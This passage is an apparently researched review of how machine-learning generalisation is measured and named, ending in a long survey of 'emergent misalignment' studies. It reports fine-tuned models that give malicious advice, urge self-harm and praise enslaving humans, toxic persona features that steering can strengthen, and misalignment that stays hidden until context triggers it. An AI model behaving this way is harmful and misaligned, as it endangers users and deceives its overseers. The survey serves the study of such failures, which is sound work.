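Wilson cites a published bound of 16.6% on the error rate, with at least 95% confidence, for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the bound is a meaningful guarantee, however many parameters the network had before compression. He adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do.

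This kind of bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the capacity bounds could not do. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost always takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all can't be much smaller than that. The formula then gives at least 107%, so it correctly offers no guarantee for a network that has learned nothing useful.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with the newer explanations of what they call benign interpolation, in which a model fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new cases. These explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training happens to find, while the older theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that makes the same connection for single models. Whether a model counts as simple also depends on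 the language used to describe it. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, and so look very simple, but as a class they have infinite capacity. Without a theorem, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, the word "simplicity" makes an unproven assumption look like the familiar advice to prefer simple theories.

They discuss compression bounds in a footnote. These bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which, they write, depends on an assumption about the learning problem.

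Each side is right about a different question. If somebody chooses a compression method beforehand and then finds a small file that classifies the training images correctly, the guarantee follows with no assumption about photographs. Wilson can therefore certify that a particular network will generalise. It is harder to explain why such small files exist for photographs of cats and why ordinary training finds them. Wilson's answer is that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask what justifies relying on that tendency. They consider three answers without endorsing any: the world itself might be simple, people might collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, or the assumption might hold only in particular fields. So researchers can measure generalisation exactly, and sometimes guarantee it, without agreeing on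 why it happens.

Even the technical vocabulary varies. Zhang and colleagues define "generalization error" as the difference between training and test error, while Wilson uses the same phrase for the error on new data. A spam filter with a training error of 2% and a test error of 5% has a generalization error of 3 percentage points by Zhang and colleagues' definition and 5% by Wilson's.

### Six kinds of generalisation

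All these results concern new cases from the same source as the training data. Researchers who study language are often interested in something more ambitious. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing, which reported 619 experiments. They found little agreement on what good generalisation is or how to test it, although almost everyone in the field considers it important. They sorted the experiments into six types:

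| Type | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Combine familiar parts in new ways | Understand "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "walk twice" |
| Structural | Handle new grammatical forms | Form the plural of an invented noun |
| Across tasks | Use what it learned on one task for another | Answer questions after training only to predict text |
| Across languages | Do in one language what it learned in another | Classify Japanese text after fine-tuning on English examples |
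| Across domains | Cope with a different topic or style | Judge reviews of a product that didn't exist during training |
| Robustness | Ignore accidental cues in the training data | Recognise a contradiction without relying on the word "not" |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another. A model that correctly forms the plurals of invented nouns may still be unable to judge a review written in slang. Besides the six types, Hupkes and colleagues also classify experiments by the researchers' motive, the kind of difference between training and test data, the source of that difference, and the stage of training at which it arises.

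Studies of generalisation don't always use tests that match their motives. More than 20% of the studies with a practical aim used data that researchers had generated or divided up artificially, and very few studies check whether results on such data carry over to ordinary text. Fully artificial data give an experimenter the most control over what is new in the test, but they least resemble what a user would type.

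Hupkes and colleagues also describe the differences between training and test data in terms of probability. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a model trained on novels has to parse telephone calls. In a label shift, the right answer for the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. A model that learned from software reviews that the phrase is negative could apply what it learned to the mascara review and get the wrong answer. Hupkes and colleagues write that when training and test data contradict each other like this, it is unclear which behaviour should count as good generalisation.

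Many studies claim to test generalisation but never check how the test data relate to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues label these studies "assumed shift". The share of such studies rose in the years before their review, which they call a movement in the wrong direction. They suspect the main reason is the growing use of very large training sets, many of which are not public.

Long before this, Langley had defended loaded words such as "understand" and "learn" in *The Terminology of Machine Learning*, because most researchers knew that their programs fell far short of what the words suggest. He thought ambiguous terms did more harm, and "generalization" was one of his two examples. On his view, a word people argue about may be safer than one everybody assumes they understand. Criticism of "emergence" has at least pushed some researchers to say which sense they mean.

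Still, the six types of generalisation have more in common than the senses of emergence do. All six compare what a model learned with how it performs on something else. Emergence by scale compares a large model with a small one, while emergence as effective description concerns a single model and its internal variables. A researcher who reads that a model "generalises" at least knows to ask what it generalises from and to.

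### Unknown training data

A held-out test is valid only if the test cases were kept out of the training data, and outsiders can't tell what a commercial language model was trained on. Rogers and Luccioni's demand for proof that the training data contained nothing relevant is therefore as hard to meet for a claim of generalisation beyond that data as for a claim of emergence.

Contamination inflates scores in a simple way. Suppose that a test has 100 questions, that 30 of them were in the training data, and that the model has memorised the answers to those 30. On the other 70, it is right half the time. Its score is:

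30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65%

Someone who assumes that all the questions were new will overestimate the model's success on new questions by 15 percentage points. No bound from learning theory corrects this error, because these bounds apply only when the model had no access to the test cases.

Rogers and Luccioni give the example of GPT-4's simulated bar exam. News reports widely repeated the claim that the model had scored in the top 10% of candidates, but another researcher soon questioned it, citing improper evaluation and possible contamination. The LM Contamination Index, a shared record of known or suspected contamination, had 375 entries when Rogers and Luccioni wrote. Secrecy is only part of the problem, since OpenAI's report on GPT-3 described how hard it was to keep benchmarks out of the training data.

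Even with a clean test, researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a question is from everything in the training set. Counting shared words doesn't work well. "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Name the author of the novel about Miss Woodhouse" have almost no words in common but have the same answer. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17 × 29?" are nearly identical, but memorising the answer to one doesn't give a model the answer to the other. Hupkes and colleagues note that the word "domain" has no precise definition either. When a training set contains a large part of the web, researchers often call a test "out-of-distribution" only because it looks unfamiliar to them.

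Researchers can get round this without seeing the training data by altering a task and checking whether the model can still do it. Rogers and Luccioni cite work in which language models failed on counterfactual versions of tasks that they could otherwise do. For example, a model that can add in base ten might be asked to add in base nine. They take such failures to suggest that the model learned a narrow shortcut rather than the general principle. They also cite an evaluation of 30 language models, all of which were sensitive to the format of the prompt and the choice of examples in it. But a model may also score lower because the altered task is harder, so researchers need to know how much people's scores fall as well.

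### Evidence of success beyond the training data

A 2024 study by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues attributed nearly all supposedly emergent abilities to in-context learning, with the model's memory and knowledge of language also contributing. Recalling something from the training data is not generalisation. Knowledge of language does carry over to sentences the model has never seen, but only within an area that the training text covers very thoroughly. In-context learning is harder to classify. Hupkes and colleagues class it as generalisation across tasks, so attributing an ability to it replaces a claim of emergence with a claim of generalisation.

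In-context learning needs its own explanation. Berti and colleagues point out that, unlike emergence by scale, it doesn't require a sudden improvement. They describe competing accounts of how it works. In one, the model infers from the examples which of many familiar kinds of text it is dealing with. In another, it recombines linguistic structures learned in training. Under either account, success on a new task would depend on how closely the task resembles something in the training data. The ability can also be fragile. They cite an experiment in which researchers continued training a model in a different language. When the switch was abrupt, in-context learning almost completely collapsed within 2,000 training steps. The model could still learn the new language, but it failed to develop the abilities that depend on in-context learning.

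Other researchers try to trace a model's answers back to its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected the probability of an answer. The study ranked a sample of pre-training documents by their influence on two models' answers, one of which had 35 billion parameters. Some of the questions asked for facts and others required reasoning.

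The researchers found that a document that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on other questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers. On average, the models also relied less on any single document for reasoning questions than for factual ones. If they had memorised the answers to the reasoning questions, each answer should have depended heavily on a few documents that contained it. The findings suggest that the models had instead learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers.

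That is good evidence against simple memorisation, but it doesn't show success far from the training data, because that data included the procedures. The ranking also covered only a sample of the pre-training documents, so it might have missed a document containing the exact answer, although this can hardly explain the similarity between different questions.

Unsolved problems make a stricter test, because a developer can't accidentally train a model on an answer that nobody has found. In 2026, AI systems began to solve some of them. One result concerned the unit distance problem, a geometry question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. These results don't show how often an attempt succeeds. The most impressive came from AI companies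 that disclosed little about their methods, and nobody outside can count the failures.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) aims to study the question systematically. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 working hours. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing.

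In the first results from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which did not count towards its score. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in one of three attempts each. It tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each without solving them.

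By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of these solutions. None of the models Epoch AI tested had a published training cut-off later than June 2026, when none of the solutions existed yet. During the test, the models had no internet access and could consult only an offline collection of mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

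These precautions rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the model had seen the answer. An overlooked proof remains possible, but it is unlikely for problems that an expert chose for their importance. On any ordinary definition, Astra succeeded on cases that were not in its training data. This doesn't establish how far it went beyond that data. A new proof may combine methods already in textbooks, as many proofs by human mathematicians do, and Epoch AI says that mathematicians still have to study the solutions to judge what kind of work they are. The result also doesn't show that nothing in the training data was relevant, and no result in mathematics could, since nobody proves theorems without having learned some mathematics.

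The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because a model might find a proof and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. The written solution to the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, while the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain. A score of 3% therefore measures what a model can do under these conditions, but it is a poor estimate of the share of such problems the model could solve.

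### When "it generalised" is an explanation

By Yudkowsky's test, saying that a model solved a problem "because it generalised" only renames the success. The word starts to explain something when it comes with an account of which cases the training will carry over to. Random sampling provides such an account for the spam filter. The filter should do about as well next week if the e-mails still come from the same source, and there is no reason to expect this if they don't. That prediction could be proved wrong, but it doesn't explain how the filter works.

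A good account can also explain failures. Hupkes and colleagues describe models that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Many of the contradictions in the training data contained a negation because of how people had written them. Some models learned to look for words like "not" in the second sentence and ignore the first. They did well on held-out questions from the same dataset, so by the usual measure they generalised. But anyone who knows about the shortcut can predict that, despite its high test score, such a model will get "The man is asleep" and "The man is not awake" wrong, since the second sentence contains "not" but follows from the first.

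Researchers worked out the method used by the small network that grokked modular addition, so they could explain why the network succeeded on pairs of numbers it had never seen. The tracing study supports a rougher prediction for language models, that they should handle new numbers well when the training data contain many examples of the procedure and badly when there are few. Researchers could test this by comparing how models perform on common and rare procedures.

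There is no such account yet for the Erdős problems. The claim that Astra generalises to research mathematics holds for at least five of them, but it doesn't explain why Astra solved those five and not most of the others, or help anyone predict which one a model will solve next.

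## Emergent misalignment and the dispute over its name

Researchers have argued publicly about what to call the malevolent answers of the fine-tuned GPT-4o. A referee for *Nature* objected to "emergent", and Betley and colleagues replied twice. Other groups then tried to explain the effect, some using the name "emergent misalignment" and some treating it as a case of generalisation. The dispute is therefore a good case for asking what difference the choice of word makes.

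### The experiment and its controls

The fine-tuning data contained 6,000 examples, according to the *Peer Review File*. In each, a user asked for help with a programming task and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. Betley and colleagues deleted the comments from the code and searched for security-related words, so that nothing in the text openly signalled bad intent.

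They also trained comparison models to rule out simpler explanations. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Training on the same insecure code did not cause misalignment either when the user in the training conversations gave a harmless reason for requesting it, such as a computer security class. One referee found this second result striking because fine-tuning seemed to work as if the model had inferred a motive for the code and adopted it. The referee who disliked the name suggested a plainer explanation, that mentioning a class gave the model a strong cue that the request was harmless.

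The last comparison was with a jailbroken model, which has lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, reports that 98% of this model's training examples were harmless and that the assistant complied with a harmful request in the other 2%. The insecure-code model was more likely than the jailbroken one to refuse harmful requests, but it behaved worse overall, sometimes giving dangerous advice in response to innocent messages such as "hey I feel bored".

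The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have bad associations, such as 666, and it became misaligned too, while models trained on ordinary lists did not.

The 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from eight selected questions. On a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the rates were lower. The sceptical referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 3% or fewer of these questions. Betley and colleagues answered that the exact rate depends on the model and the question, and that a model telling users to kill themselves is a serious problem even if it happens a few per cent of the time. That is a fair defence of the claim that the effect exists, but a rate from eight selected questions is a poor guide to a model's general behaviour.

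Later studies found higher rates with other models and data. In their reply to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite these figures from one of them:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Harmful legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Harmful security advice | 51% | 14% |
| Insecure code | 48% | not given |

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) describe small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, up from earlier figures of 6% and 69%. Coherence matters because a model that is merely confused may also produce alarming sentences.

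All these rates depend on a second language model, the judge, which scores the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate changed substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with a different judge or cut-off. The paper's benchmark therefore tests eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

### The argument with the referees

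The sceptical referee proposed the name "narrow-to-wide misalignment", which describes the result without any claim about how it arises. The referee also argued that calling the effect emergence would require evidence that it generalises beyond code. This condition is unusual because most definitions of emergence don't mention generalisation.

Betley and colleagues first replied that other publications already used the term, so changing it would be impractical. The referee was not convinced, cited Krakauer and colleagues on the misuse of complex-systems vocabulary, and told them not to make *Nature* "complicit in this confusion". The referee suggested that they could change the name and publicly explain why. In their second reply, Betley and colleagues quoted the definition by scale, said the paper it came from had 4,000 citations, and noted that *Nature Human Behaviour* had already published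 an article with "emergent" in its title. They also added a remark to their introduction that the word has a different meaning in research on language models.

The practical argument is reasonable, since a name that other papers use helps readers find the work, whatever the name means. The appeal to the definition by scale is weak. According to yongzx, the original 2025 paper distinguished its own use of "emergent" from that of researchers who "use 'emergent' to mean arising from scale". Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Misalignment became more frequent in larger models, except in Google's Gemma family, but the definition by scale requires smaller models to lack the ability altogether. The weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested showed almost no misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code, but even very small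 models show it after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Whether the effect counts as emergent by scale therefore depends on the fine-tuning data.

*Emergent Misalignment: Narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, became *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* in *Nature*. The new title is close to the referee's "narrow-to-wide", though the word "emergent" remains in the text. The authors rewrote the whole article to answer the referees, reach a broader audience and fit the journal's format, and any of these aims could explain the new title.

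Another referee asked how the effect differs from goal misgeneralisation, an older term for a system that learns the wrong goal in training and competently pursues it in new situations. For example, a game-playing program trained on levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end may learn to run right, and will then run past the coin if someone moves it. The referee thought almost any misaligned goal could count as emergent misalignment, because goals always involve behaviour in new situations.

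Betley and colleagues agreed that both terms describe unintended generalisation outside the training distribution, but they doubted that their models had goals. In one test, it made no important difference whether the model was told that an answer would gain points or lose them, although it should have if the model was pursuing a goal. The referee who had raised the question accepted this and recommended publication. The sceptical referee still thought that the model had inferred a hidden objective. In their second reply, Betley and colleagues said that the misaligned answers were too varied to serve any single objective and looked more like character traits.

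This exchange shows that terms based on generalisation can also carry strong assumptions. "Goal misgeneralisation", unlike "emergent misalignment", implies that a model has a goal.

The sceptical referee also doubted that the result was surprising. Earlier research had found a single direction in language models' activations that controls whether they refuse harmful requests, so a narrow dataset might easily disable refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal protects against users with bad intentions, while their models gave harmful answers to users who had none. The results for the jailbroken model support their reply, because it refused much less often but did not behave like the insecure-code model.

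### Other names

Most researchers who use "emergent misalignment" also call the effect generalisation. Betley and colleagues described it in conference slides as "a surprising instance of out-of-distribution generalization". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original name and explains that models trained on narrow misaligned behaviour generalise to worse behaviour outside the training distribution. For a related line of work, Betley chose the name "weird generalization", which still conveys surprise but doesn't mention emergence.

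OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) uses "generalization" in its title and "emergent" in its subtitle, "A misaligned persona feature controls emergent misalignment". The article treats emergent misalignment as an especially strong case of misalignment generalisation, so the two names are compatible. Misalignment that spreads from one set of insecure code to another is also generalisation, but people wouldn't call it emergent misalignment.

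Some people who have tried to reproduce the effect would reserve "emergent" for a shift in the model's persona, meaning the character it seems to adopt, and exclude overfitting to the style of the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on database queries might answer a worried patient with a line of database code. An automatic judge could mark this as misaligned because it doesn't help the patient, although the model has only used a format in the wrong setting. Both this and a persona shift are unwanted generalisation, so the narrower use of "emergent" would make a distinction that "generalisation" alone can't. The distinction is hard to apply, however, because a model that picks up the style of a cruel fictional character has arguably changed its persona too.

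The word "broad" is also disputed. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* argued that the misalignment crossed topics but stayed within a fairly narrow area, requests for open-ended advice. Soligo replied that this was a question of definitions. She and her colleagues use "domain" to mean a subject such as medicine, so a model that learns bad medical advice and then gives harmful answers about something else has crossed domains. The disagreement is partly about wording, but experiments can also test whether a change of subject or a change of task does more to stop the effect from spreading.

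### A misaligned persona

OpenAI's researchers think fine-tuning causes emergent misalignment by strengthening a persona already present in the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to give wrong information on one subject at a time. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding wrong answers. In its written reasoning, o3-mini occasionally described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

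*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each active only some of the time. The researchers trained it on the model's activations from before fine-tuning, expecting the relevant features to have formed in pre-training. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In the pre-training text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature and reports that it also responds to jailbreak prompts that try to give the assistant a different character.

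The researchers then changed the feature's strength directly, a technique called steering. Increasing it in the original model produced misaligned answers. Reducing it made the fine-tuned models better behaved, almost completely suppressing misalignment in the insecure-code model but working less well on a model trained to give bad legal information. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment. However, the intervention is crude, and at strengths high enough to cause misalignment the answers were sometimes incoherent.

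In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models whose weights are public. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that might have produced these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

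Models that become misaligned may change in other ways besides gaining a villainous persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features related to answering questions and giving advice. Strengthening these features made misaligned models behave better, but weakening many of them did little to make the original model misaligned. They therefore seem to protect against misalignment, while the persona features cause it.

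OpenAI also reversed the effect by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, which brought its measured misalignment down to 0%. OpenAI calls this "emergent re-alignment", although by then it was no longer surprising that a narrow dataset could have a broad effect. Dubiński and colleagues warn that measures that remove misalignment on the usual test questions can leave it hidden until something in the context triggers it.

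### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The persona account doesn't fully explain why training a model to give bad medical advice makes it misaligned in other areas too. The model could reduce its loss on the training examples just by learning to give bad medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to answer this in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* by training models to be misaligned only in the narrow way and comparing the results.

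They found that narrow misalignment takes extra effort to produce. Mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not work. They had to add a penalty to the training that grew whenever the model's answers on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. This gave them two solutions to the same task, one general and one narrow, which they compared in three ways:

| Property | What they measured | Result |
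|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | How far the loss on the training data falls for a given size of change to the model | The general solution lowers it more |
| Stability | How much the training loss suffers when researchers disturb the solution slightly | The general solution suffers less |
| Significance | How much a change of a given size affects predictions on pre-training text | The general solution has a greater effect |

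The efficiency result resembles one from the grokking experiments, where the general method of addition needed smaller weights than memorised answers did. In both, the more general solution is also more efficient for the network. This is an account of generalisation in the ordinary sense, even though the paper's title calls the effect emergent. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have no strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a model will generalise, and that they did no experiments on pre-training.

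They also compared models that had become misaligned through training on different datasets. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned answers to get a direction in activation space. The directions from different models had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, and removing one model's direction from another model made the second less misaligned. They concluded that different misaligned models learn the same direction.

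### Which data spread to which behaviour

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is expected generalisation and that researchers should study the training data first. They fine-tuned six models on up to four harmful datasets, making twelve combinations in all, and tested them on 822 prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts:

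distance = 1 − cosine similarity (prompt, average training prompt)

The distance is 0 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, because their cosine similarity is then 1. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

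In their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. However, Li and colleagues' figure is less precise than it looks. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the result for the layer of the network with the best correlation. The language model's scores for the answers correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). For the three advice datasets, though not for insecure code, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly.

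Distance could not predict the effect of adding a random token or two to the end of a question, which hardly changes the question's meaning but changed the evil scores a great deal. To predict this effect, the researchers had to fit a new measure to the models' scores on other prompts. Its correlations with the changes in score ranged from 0.53 to 0.75.

The claim that the effect is predictable is compatible with Betley and colleagues' claim that nobody had predicted it. Li and colleagues found a pattern in an effect that was already known, and they used data from the fine-tuned models to choose the layer. Their method ranks prompts by how badly a misaligned model will answer them, but they haven't shown that it can predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

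The format of the training data affects how often models give misaligned answers. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%, although the content stayed the same. A single direction also can't explain every case, because Li and colleagues found that the directions described by Soligo and colleagues were similar among models trained on advice but not between those models and one trained on insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased it to 15.28%.

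Their argument against the persona account is less convincing. They told the original models to act evil and found almost no correlation on average between distance and evil answers (−0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models). They concluded that fine-tuning does something different from adopting an evil persona. But the four models in this comparison differed widely. The evil instruction gave a correlation of −0.66 for Olmo, close to the −0.65 from fine-tuning, and +0.69 for Gemma. A persona could also become active mainly in situations that resemble the training data, which would fit both the distance results and OpenAI's steering experiments.

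Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, addressed the commenter's question of whether subject or task does more to limit the spread. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), with 4,100 training prompts for each of the twelve combinations. They then fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for one combination and tested it on all twelve.

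Misalignment spread more easily between subjects than between tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring gave many more harmful answers to other tutoring requests, on any subject, than a model trained on harmful critiques. Training on harmful advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language where they controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were. The commenter was therefore partly right, because the kind of request limits the effect, but the misalignment also spread to other tasks.

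An earlier version of this study, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, argued that emergent misalignment is "better understood as a data-mediated transfer phenomenon". "Transfer" here means much the same as "generalisation". The new title drops the phrase, but the experiments still test which data affect which behaviour.

Another explanation concerns the chat template, the fixed markers that developers put around every message to show who is speaking. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning attaches the harmful behaviour to these markers, so it also appears in unrelated conversations that contain them. In an example on the project's web page, a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice described people as easy to influence. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of the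 opening markers with the one from the model before fine-tuning, it praised human kindness instead.

Betley and colleagues had already found that the template matters. They fine-tuned a base model, one that has had only pre-training, on insecure code in two formats. When the markers labelled the programmer as an assistant, 58.2% of the model's answers to the test were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when they labelled the programmer as a second user. With secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. This supports the hypothesis about the template, but it also fits the persona account, since a model might learn from the label that the assistant has a bad character.

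The model's pre-training also affects the result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses emergent misalignment to test how fine-tuning generalises. The researchers took copies of a model from different stages of pre-training and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pre-training. The fine-tuning data alone therefore can't determine how far misalignment will spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still calls the reason for such broad generalisation contested.

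### Whether the name changed the research

The name "emergent misalignment" is useful mainly because it identifies a particular finding. Betley and colleagues, in their second reply to the referees, counted 72 citations in a little over seven months and noted follow-up work by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A short, distinctive name probably made the work easier to discuss, but a language model that praises the enslavement of humans would have attracted attention under any name.

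"Emergent" also signals surprise, which is a poor basis for a lasting name. Nobody expected the effect in early 2025, but testing for it was standard by 2026. If researchers learn to predict it reliably, the name will become outdated, as Lewes expected "emergent" to become for water.

"Generalisation" points more directly to a question that experiments can answer, which is what training data spread to what behaviour. It also connects the finding to a wider problem. Soligo and colleagues say in their slides that emergent misalignment itself is not very concerning, because it is obvious and involves no deception, and that they worry more about other unexpected generalisations that nobody has noticed yet. But saying that a model trained on bad medical advice "generalised" doesn't predict whether it will next misbehave in tutoring or in poetry. Li and colleagues' distance and Askin and colleagues'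 grid do produce testable predictions.

Li and colleagues claim that the way researchers framed the effect has held the field back. They say earlier work treated it as unexpected, collected new examples without a unifying principle and explained them by attributing human characteristics to models. They don't test this claim, and there is good evidence against a strong version of it, because the name "emergent misalignment" hasn't stopped researchers from asking about data. OpenAI put "generalization" in the title of its paper four months after the original preprint appeared. Soligo and colleagues asked why models prefer the general solution while keeping "emergent" in their own title. *TAME* (2026) examines which individual tokens in the training data carry the signal for the effect and also keeps the name, as do Li and colleagues.

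*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is the best candidate for a paper influenced by the word "emergent". It takes emergent misalignment to mean that a model becomes misaligned abruptly, and cites Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that such jumps can result from the choice of metric. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as a broad effect of training on a narrow task, which doesn't require the change to be abrupt.

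Rao and colleagues trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, testing it at intervals with the eight usual questions. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. The researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This is a warning about experiments on realignment, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's result with secure code had the same flaw.

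Even here, Rao and colleagues might have looked for a sudden change whatever the effect was called. They set out to reproduce an experiment in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training.

No study appears to have tested whether the name affects which experiments people run. The change of title in *Nature* might have provided a comparison, but researchers who cite the article, including Li and colleagues, still call the effect emergent misalignment. One test would be to describe the finding to two groups of researchers, using a different name for each group, and compare the experiments they propose.
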